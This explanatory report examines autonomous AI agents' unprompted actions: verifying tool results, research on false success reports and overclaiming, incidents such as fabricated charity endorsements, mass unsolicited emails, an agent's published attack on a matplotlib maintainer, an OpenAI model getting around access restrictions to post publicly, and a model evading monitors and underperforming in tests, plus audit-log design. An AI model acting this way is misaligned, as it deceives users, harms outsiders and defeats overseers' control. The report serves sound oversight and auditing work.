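$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t).$$

The effect of the action $a_t$ is the change in the state of the world from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The agent receives only an observation $o_{t+1}$, which depends partly on its existing beliefs $b_t$. In one example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and otherwise a network delay or system error leaves them on.

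The identifier m-83f2 shows that the email service accepted the invoice email. The email could still bounce, land in a spam folder or reach someone who has left the magazine. The agent can look for a bounce message an hour later and check after a few weeks whether the money has arrived. After editing a file, it can read the file again. These checks use a separate source of information, so they can reveal errors that don't appear in the tool's reply.

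The check also has to test what the action was meant to achieve. For example, before Audel repaired its own memory, the agent had already tested the faulty part, and the test had succeeded.

### Audel's repair of its memory

On 5 August 2026, Audel built a small background process to watch its thoughts and bring related memories back into them. Nobody had asked for this. When Audel called the process directly, it worked. According to Laude, the repair that followed that night took 48 minutes:

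1. **Check.** At 23:11 UTC, with nobody talking to it, Audel decided to find out whether the process was actually connected to its stream of thoughts.
2. **Diagnosis.** The harness was passing each new thought to the process through a pipe, a channel between programs. The process never read the pipe. It looked for the thought in an environment variable, a named setting that nothing had ever set. It had therefore run on every thought and found nothing each time.
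3. **Confirmation.** Audel searched all its code to make sure that nothing set the variable. It also checked its other background processes for the same mistake and found none.
4. **First edit.** Audel tried to change the code so that the process would read the pipe. The edit failed without an error message.
5. **Second edit.** Audel noticed that the code hadn't changed and applied the edit again.
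6. **Test.** This time Audel tested the whole path and confirmed that memories were appearing in its thoughts.

No person directed the repair or gave permission for it. Laude's team later added the new code to the shared version of Headlong. Until then, the change affected only Audel and the machine it ran on.

Two ordinary tests wrongly suggested that the memory worked, and an agent that trusted either result would have reported that it did. When called directly, the process could find memories if it was given a thought as input, but in normal use nothing gave it one. The first edit also looked successful until Audel checked the file.

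The account comes from Headlong's developers, who chose the episode to show what their agent can do. They published 15 steps out of 343 log lines from that period. They acknowledge that they judge Audel's independent work mostly by impression, so the episode doesn't show how often such repairs succeed. Audel accidentally stopped its own service three times, once while trying to put this same memory process into use.

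### Errors without an error message

Models handle a failure much better when the tool reports it openly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest, whether or not the model intended to deceive, if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not providing one, such as a policy against sharing balances.

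These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash under a typical developer's prompt, with 86 questions for each kind of failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "error", with a server fault or timeout | 0.0% |
| "ok", but the reply broke off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", but no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok", but with outdated information | 18.6% |
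| "ok", but with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok", but with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. When Sethi and colleagues added a sentence that made the model label the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering, the share fell to 0.87%. They suggest the model had previously had no explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

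The main model was already old in September 2026, and the tools only looked things up. A tool for sending or deleting could probably mislead a model in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this. The remedy may also be less effective in longer tasks. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results, switched to other sources or made up files without saying so, and instructions in the prompt reduced this only a little.

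### The wrong target

An action on the wrong target can be harder to notice because the tool may correctly report that it worked. For example, Laude added a guard to stop Audel from shutting itself down. The guard was meant to protect only Audel's service, but it also blocked legitimate attempts to stop other agents on the same machine. Two days later, Audel was running its tests without being asked and found one that hung. It traced the problem to the guard and narrowed the rule to its own service.

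How often agents act on the wrong target is hard to establish. Benchmarks that compare the final state of a database with the correct one count a change to the wrong booking as a failure, but they usually don't separate it from other failures. The best evidence in this area is about what agents report after they act.

### Reports of work that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight families of models. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund. Advani found 616 such false successes, which made up 36% of failed conversations and about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often used its reasoning to argue that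 the action must have worked instead of checking.

False successes made up a little under half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% of those in the telephone-company tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. An agent may have less opportunity to make a false claim when someone else can see the effect. But only one set of tasks allowed this, so something else about it could explain the difference.

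Using another language model to judge the conversation helped little. When Advani allowed the best judge to flag 10% of conversations, it found 13% of the false successes. A simple statistical program trained on the words in the conversations found 72%, although half of its alarms were false. The judges tended to rate a task as successful when the agent's closing message was confident. For important actions, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system.

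Newer models have the same problem when they report how much work they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they did it. All the files fitted into the models' context, and the researchers did not break any tools. They counted a file as opened if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file.

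| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In more than half of all runs, the agent left files unopened and either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. The study is about reading, so it doesn't show how often an agent falsely claims to have sent an email. Another limitation is that a language model sorted the reports into categories, though it had an exact list of the files the agent had opened.

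### Whether a false report is a lie

Researchers disagree about how to describe such reports. *DecepEval* (2026) uses the word deception for false or misleading statements that an agent makes in pursuit of its objectives, such as claiming a successful download after the tool has reported that the file doesn't exist. *MCAIR* (2026) leaves intention out. For a task $x$, a sequence of steps $\tau$ and a final report $R$, it defines a report as unfaithful when

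$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x,R).$$

The left side is 1 if the steps support the conclusion that the agent completed the task and 0 if they don't. The right side is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. The condition therefore holds only when the report claims a success that the steps don't support.

The second definition is easier to apply, and it avoids blaming the model for a fault in the harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers by commercial models that had made no successful tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. The harness read the final answer first and ended the run without executing the call, and the answer contained the result the model had expected. A harness that stopped the model after each tool call and waited for the result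 would have prevented this.

A false report is more serious when the user didn't ask for the work, because they may know about it only from the agent. If the agent reports in the morning that it found and sent a forgotten invoice, the user has little reason to check, whereas someone who had asked for the invoice to be sent would probably notice if no payment came. The harness could reduce this risk by attaching the email service's receipt to the report, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

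## Cases in which agents' own initiatives reached outsiders

When an agent writes to a stranger or changes something in public, the first person to notice a mistake is often someone other than its user. Agents have reached outsiders in these ways in several known cases since autumn 2025. In nearly all of them, a person set the goal and the agent chose how to pursue it. A goal as broad as reducing poverty leaves the agent a great deal of choice.

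### Emails to charities and game journalists

The AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, an American nonprofit. It began in April 2025 with four agents that had a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. Sage has since added more models and periodically set new goals. Each agent has a Google account and can send email.

One goal in autumn 2025 was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person might qualify for, and the four Claude agents then promoted it by emailing charities. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle. The agents made a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* game, and wrote to game journalists and podcast hosts. In both cases, the agents emailed strangers on their own initiative.

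*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November post by AI Village's organisers, reports that the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. The post originally said they had sent 300, but this was corrected.

Most of the emails contained false statements. Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and it turned the tool down twice, in separate replies to Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal meant somebody had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus eventually described Heifer as "deploying globally", although the refusal was in its own notes, which were part of every prompt. For the puzzle, agents invented testimonials, user numbers and teachers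 who used it in class.

The organisers found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Still, a charity that believed the endorsement in the email might have sent poor families to a tool that no other charity had adopted.

The goal alone doesn't explain why the agents sent so many emails. GPT-5 sent seven messages with similar made-up claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones, and o3 sent none. The Claude models may have a stronger tendency to write to people, but the agents also shared a chat and picked up each other's ideas, so they don't count as four independent cases.

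### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025, the organisers gave ten agents a new goal for the week: to do as many acts of kindness as they could and make them as wonderful as possible. The acts should benefit a variety of people, and each counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's record of that week, includes the full message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the record's summary, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors, so the numbers below may not be exact.

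The agents mostly chose to thank people by email. Haiku sent 24 messages on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The total for the week was in the hundreds. Recipients included Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. When people had hidden their addresses on the code-hosting site GitHub, Opus found a way to look them up.

The agents carefully checked that their emails had gone out, using a procedure called "Law M" that included looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and for the email in the Sent folder. But the organisers had asked for confirmation that the recipient was pleased. GPT-5.2 even put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its email to the Carpentries, a teaching nonprofit, which discouraged the reply it needed for the act to count. By Christmas Day the agents had one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

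The complaints arrived that day. Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, responded to the thank-you email he received with a furious public post. Dan Abramov, another software developer, wrote to the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the subject. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public data to reconstruct how the email to Pike came about.

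On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They stopped, but began preparing contributions to open-source software, which would also have taken up strangers' time. About half an hour later, he ruled those out too.

The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness, which includes GPT-5.1's line that kindness without the option to decline "is just pressure with a smile". A person who had contacted Opus for an interview suggested a web form where people could ask for help, and the agents built one. They asked Binksmith to approve it but had no answer by the end of the day.

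The agents changed direction quickly, but they did so after an explicit ban. The ban came so close to the complaints that nobody can tell whether the complaints alone would have stopped them. The agents then turned to unrequested code contributions, which suggests that they at first understood the ban as a rule about email.

### What the organisers and their critics disagree about

In a response that Willison quotes, Binksmith argues that the experiment should show how well agents do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that they can't do these without contact with the outside world. He explains that the agents had written to few people until shortly before, and that he expected little time to be lost. He concedes that the organisers should probably have acted during the poverty goal. He also considers it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue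 open-ended goals. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, quotes that remark sarcastically and points out that the agents had raised only $1,984 for charity by late September.

Willison objects that agents wrote to strangers without a person reviewing the messages. He thinks a human should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He doesn't object to the errors in the emails, which he thinks anyone should expect. In his view, the signature made things worse because some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

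Binksmith could have observed much of what he wanted without any email being delivered. If a person had held the message to Pike for review, the logs would still have recorded that Opus chose to thank him, how it found his address and what it wrote. The experiment would have lost only the recipients' reactions. Those were informative, since Binksmith admits they were more negative than the organisers would have predicted, but the recipients hadn't agreed to take part. His argument is stronger for tasks such as organising an event, where the outcome depends on how other people reply.

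### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the library's code. The agent reported that the change cut the time for one operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that the maintainers had set this task aside so that beginners could learn from it. He had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer measuring and describing it than making the change would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the particular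 machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

The agent described its response in a blog post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement of his. It then wrote an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its website and linked to it in a comment under the closed request. The link didn't work at first, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. Willison (2026) quotes from the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

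About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then reported on the affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the story. The agent published an apology but left the attack online.

Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be. He had experimented with coding agents himself, recognised that the author was one, and had time that day to spend hours drafting his own account. He still worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version.

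### How far the operator had directed it

Some days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously with a statement, which Shambaugh reproduces. The operator had assigned the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects and submit the changes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own checks for mentions on GitHub, respond to issues, and blog frequently about its work and its dealings with other people. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

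The operator denies having ordered the attack or read the article before publication, as The Decoder also reports. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing, since the sentences on either side are denials. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator answered "you should act more professional" and kept it running. It was still active six days after the attack.

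OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. This agent's file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to let humans or AI intimidate it. It also contained "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

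Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives each a probability:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and posed as an agent | 5% |

Shambaugh's main evidence against a human author is the account's pattern of activity on GitHub. He found that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a blogger's comment on the affair at jmason.ie, cites the volume and style of the posts as further reasons to doubt that a person was writing them.

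This evidence is weaker on whether the operator directed the agent. Fifty-nine hours of activity show that software was running, but the operator could have messaged it at any point, and the only available activity log covers GitHub. The agent commented that its operator's guidance came after the incident, but Shambaugh puts little weight on this because the agent also claimed in the same exchange to have deployed itself. The operator is anonymous, and nobody can check the agent's comment against its full log.

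The operator's admissions are the most credible part of the statement, because they reflect badly on the operator, who had told the agent to publish and to answer people without asking first. Someone who read those instructions could have predicted a blog post about the rejected code, and someone who had also read the character file might have predicted a rude one. Searching a volunteer's record for material to use against him goes further than a rude post. The attack was therefore probably the agent's idea, but the operator had already given it permission to publish whatever it came up with.

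The operator called the project a kind of "social experiment". AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* calls that description a "sorry excuse" and argues that anyone who lets an agent contact people unsupervised risks harassing them. The agent stopped its activity on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

### Unauthorised means to an assigned task

An agent with a narrow assignment can still act on its own initiative. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI was using a new model internally for long tasks, including an evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model found an improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only in Slack, but the model followed the contest's public instructions, which called for a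 submission on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had failed at that step and given up.

The model got the aim of publishing from the contest's instructions. It prioritized those instructions, which were written for the general public, over an order from the people it was working for, and treated the restrictions as an obstacle. Publishing a better way to train small models is fairly harmless, but the same persistence could expose a customer's files.

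OpenAI noticed the problem itself and acknowledges in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that its existing tests had not captured failures of this kind. It paused access to the model, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more insight and control. It then restored limited access.

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent used unauthorised means on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In both cases a person assigned the task, and the agent chose a way of doing it that nobody had permitted.

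In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). The actions were clustered, since 19 actions spread randomly across the runs would have affected about 18 of them. Perhaps a few tasks were more likely than others to lead to such actions, or perhaps an agent that had taken one was more likely to take another.

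Willison (2026) quotes a message from the same month in which an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, told its user that an Australian gym booking site let it cancel other people's reservations. The agent had "tested" this on the person at the head of the waiting list, which moved the user from fourth place to third. It reported this openly to the user as good news, but the person who lost the place may never have learned why.

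### Sorting the cases by ends and means

In another case, which is harder to classify, AI agents sent two emails to the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026 (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One agent introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance with a server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. Its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity or forge documents.

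Writing to an expert about security is not an obvious way to earn $5.25, so this agent may have adopted an aim of its own. It may also have hoped that the contact would help it earn the money. The only description of its task is in its own email. Schneier suspects that the training data present him as the person to write to about security problems because many people write to him about them.

| Case | What people asked for | What the agent added | What the agent chose |
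|---|---|---|---|
| Charities and journalists | Reduce poverty; create a popular puzzle | A benefits tool, bulk emails, false endorsements | Means, and intermediate aims |
| Acts of kindness | Kind acts that recipients confirm they appreciate | Hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails | Means |
| Matplotlib | Fix bugs, submit changes, blog, respond to people | Research on a maintainer and a public attack | Probably a new end |
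| Email to Schneier | Raise a wallet to $10, by the agent's account | A message about security | Unclear |
| OpenAI model on GitHub | Improve a training method, report only in Slack | A public submission | Means |
| Medicare portal | An assigned task | Steps beyond its authorisation | Means |
| UK test runs | Assigned test tasks | 19 unsanctioned internet actions | Means |
| Gym waiting list | Probably a place in a class | Cancelling a stranger's reservation | Means |

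The distinction between choosing a means and choosing a goal is clearest when the assignment is narrow. Agents with the broader goal of reducing poverty built a benefits tool, then set out to promote it, and emailed charities to do so. Each step served the one before it and became the goal of the next, so an agent with a broad goal chooses many smaller goals along the way.

The matplotlib case could also go in either group. If the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted, the attack was a bad means to that end. But the agent's list of next steps included documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Nobody had asked it to campaign for anything, and campaigning does not help fix bugs in scientific software.

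All the agents in the table had some kind of task, so the cases are evidence about what agents add to a task, and much weaker evidence about what agents do without one. Szeider's agents had no task, but they could reach only the experimenter.

### Why the cases don't give a rate of harm

These cases show that a type of failure happens but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the unprompted actions that passed without incident, such as useful reminders or correct repairs. Ten harmful incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had taken 10,000 unprompted actions, but one in a million if they had taken ten million.

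The count of failures is incomplete too. Pike and Schneier are well known, and Shambaugh knew enough about agents to investigate, but someone who deletes a strange email, or believes it, leaves no public trace. In the AI Village, the logs would allow a count of the emails, but most recipients never replied. Their silence could mean that they were pleased or annoyed, or that the message went to spam.

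The UK institute does report the total number of test runs. But 8% of test runs does not mean 8% of everyday use, because the tasks, tools and safeguards differ. An unsanctioned action also doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

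## How an unprompted action is recorded and traced

Scott Shambaugh could only estimate the likelihood that an agent had attacked him without its operator's direction, because no outsider could check the agent's full log. An investigator can start by comparing a requested action with the request. If an agent sends an unprompted email, the investigator instead has to find out what started the run, what the agent had read, and whether any standing permission covered the email.

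### What to compare the action with

A standing rule can partly take the place of the request. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an agent must have four things to be checkable: a policy with a version number, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" has none of these, while "A person approved every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March" comes much closer because it specifies the actions and the period.

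The check can show that the agent followed the policy or that it broke it, but often the records don't contain enough information to tell. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one missing field can cause this. If a policy requires approval before sending and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.

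A policy covers only whether the agent was allowed to act. If the agent mistakenly sends an invoice that the rules allowed, an investigator needs the agent's sources and stated reason to find out why.

### The record of one email

Suppose that a timer wakes an agent at 03:00, and it finds that the user never billed a magazine for an article. It saves a draft and asks about it in the morning. The user approves, and the agent sends the invoice. A useful record of this invented case would have these fields:

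| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Timer at 03:00, no message from a person | Scheduler |
| Context read | Editor's email accepting the March article; folder of sent invoices, with no match; checklist, version 12 | Harness |
| Stated reason | "The March article has not been billed." | Model |
| Permission relied on | Grant g-0147, which the user approved at 08:12 for this recipient and this file | Authorization server |
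| Exact call | send_email to accounts@magazine.example, with the full text and the file's hash | Harness |
| Result | "ok", message m-83f2 | Email service |
| Observed effect | No bounce by 09:15; payment three weeks later | Mail server and bank |
| Agent and owner | Billing agent, version 2.4, acting for the user | Identity system |

A grant is a permission that a separate program, the authorization server, issues and records. The grant includes the recipient and a hash of the invoice file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so the user's approval covers only this invoice.

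The context field includes a search that found nothing, because the agent's idea depended on there being no earlier invoice. If the log listed only the documents the agent opened, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had looked for one.

The log also needs to record failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent was working normally or trying to get around the policy.

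A draft from the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a shorter list of minimum fields. It covers the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and whether it was authorised, the time and a shared identifier, the agent's risk status, and later events such as a withdrawn permission. Zhao notes that the list doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. It also has no field for the trigger, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether anyone had asked for the email.

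### One identifier across several systems

No single system holds all these fields. The scheduler has the trigger, the authorization server has the approval, and the mail gateway, which all outgoing email passes through, has the delivery. A correlation identifier, which every system copies into its own log, lets an investigator put the pieces together:

```
scheduler             03:00:00  act-58c1  timer fired
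agent log             03:04:10  act-58c1  draft saved, approval requested
authorization server  08:12:31  act-58c1  user approved grant g-0147
agent log             08:12:34  act-58c1  send_email with grant g-0147
mail gateway          08:12:35  act-58c1  delivered to accounts@magazine.example
```

The identifier must stay with the invoice from the night run to the morning run. Otherwise, the approved email will appear to have no origin, and the investigator will have to match entries by time and recipient, which is unreliable when an agent sends several similar emails.

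Zhao uses a constructed teaching case to show how such records settle a firm's claim that a person approves every external email. Under the policy, a person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email is sent.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log, the authorization server and the gateway agree on recipient and attachment | Complied |
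| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but no grant in the server's complete log | Violated |
| tx-31 | No grant or identifier in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry for it | Undecidable, since a person may have used the account |

The tx-23 violation alone refutes the firm's claim for the whole month. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because the firm would need a complete outside record of the agent's emails and a matching grant for every one. The chat confirmation doesn't count because the agent's side wrote it, and even a proper grant wouldn't show what the person understood when approving.

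### What a hash chain protects

An operator who wants to hide a mistake can edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this easier to detect by linking each entry to the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 3, its hash $h_3$ changes, and so does every later hash, because each hash is calculated using the previous one. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored values no longer match. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that also includes a running number in each hash, so its checker can report whether an entry is missing or altered.

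The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and Schneier and Kelsey later developed a version for logs on untrusted machines. The technique also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for one system that checks each tool call, then signs and chains the record, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply.

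However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 3 and recalculate every later hash, so the new chain is consistent and passes the check. Others can detect the rewrite only if someone else has a copy of the latest hash from before the change, which won't match the recalculated one. The operator can still rewrite any entries added after the last such copy, so a busy agent needs to hand one over often. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

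A hash can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding harness a hash chain and then made the harness falsify its own records. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14, and the chain passed the check in all 28.

Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in the records showed that anything was missing.

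### Why a careful reader isn't enough

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers would notice a false record. They made one careful change to each of 115 records, then showed the altered and original versions separately to three models and to groups of three people.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Original records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
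| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but only by distrusting two in five of the genuine records.

A second record, which the harness could not write to, worked much better. The researchers logged all messages between the harness and the model from outside, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. They compared this log with the harness's own. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's log, and entries found only in the harness's log had been invented or changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 genuine records.

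The comparison did worse in an earlier test, where it flagged 37 of 115 genuine records under the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. This was mostly because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates may differ for an agent that handles a user's mail for months. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. For email, a mail gateway that the agent can't control could keep such a record.

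### Two agents that keep everything

Headlong and Springdrift both keep append-only logs, meaning that the software normally adds entries and leaves old ones alone. They organise them differently.

When a Headlong agent starts a copy of itself to work on a subproblem, the copy writes its own branch of the log, and its results can later merge back into the main stream. Laude counted 64 such merges in Audel's first two days and 12 in the following twelve days. An investigator tracing an idea's origin may therefore have to follow it into a branch. This is easier because a copy can read the logs of the agents it came from, including what they had already tried.

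The harness builds the model's context from this log, with recent entries in full and older ones as increasingly short summaries. Laude explains in the project's README that the original entries remain available. But to reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know which summary the model received at the time, because that summary may have left out a detail that is still in the log.

Springdrift, a harness designed to be auditable, keeps a tree-shaped log (Brady, 2026). Each cycle of work starts from an input by a user or the scheduler, and all model calls, tool calls, safety decisions and work by helper agents branch off from it. Someone can therefore trace a tool call back up the tree to its trigger. Headlong's main stream has no such starting point for each piece of work, because one thought leads to the next.

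Brady ran one Springdrift agent over 23 days, and it operated on 19 of them and produced 24,035 log entries. In a sample audit of a 56-second cycle on 28 March 2026, he lists six model calls and five tool calls, and says anyone could reconstruct the episode from the logs alone. He says this is when the agent diagnosed a bug in its own software, but elsewhere in the paper he dates that diagnosis to 15 March, so a reader would need the logs to find out which episode the audit describes.

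The agent also found a fault in the tool its helper agents used to ask the operator questions. The tool put their text into the main agent's input as if the operator had written it. The log could therefore attribute an action to a person's request when the idea had come from another part of the same system. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool.

Neither log is safe from someone with full access to the machine. Audel has such access, so it could presumably change its own log. By default, though, Headlong confines an agent's commands to a container. Springdrift saves its files in git, a version-control system that links versions by hash, and can send them to another server. The second copy helps against a rewrite only if the operator can't change it. Brady's evidence comes from one agent and one operator, with examples he selected.

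### How an outsider traced the email to Rob Pike

The AI Village publishes a replay of its agents' work, and in December 2025 Willison used it to find out how one of them had come to thank Rob Pike. He couldn't easily find the email in the replay, but he noticed that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts. He saved everything the page loaded, searched the files for Pike's name, and had the coding agent Claude Code extract the relevant entries and put them in order. They cover six minutes on Christmas Day:

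| Time (UTC) | What Claude Opus 4.5 reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address in a public code change and typed it into a new email |
| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject line |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed six paragraphs but not sent them |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the email, and the count in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59 |

These entries are the agent's own reports, but Pike's public screenshot of the email is a separate record. It shows the time as 5:43 AM, which matches the log to the minute if his mailbox was set to Sydney time, 11 hours ahead of UTC.

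Willison could establish the trigger, the agent's steps and the result without the organisers' help only because they had published the data. He found no approval for this email, which is consistent with nobody having reviewed the agents' messages before they went out. The timeline is less informative about why the agent chose Pike. It contains a description of him as "a legendary figure" and a list of his work, but no explanation of why a stranger's thank-you note would please him.

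### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The stated reason is the hardest field to verify. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. They produce this text in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out something that influenced the action, even though it often seems to explain it.

The evidence from 2025 was already mixed. In Szeider's experiment, a Gemini agent wrongly predicted its own next step. When the AI Village's organisers examined the reasoning behind their agents' false emails, they found no stated intention to deceive, so either there was none or the agents hadn't written it down. According to Gizmodo, a paper that year by researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI has also said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce unwanted behaviour.

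OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

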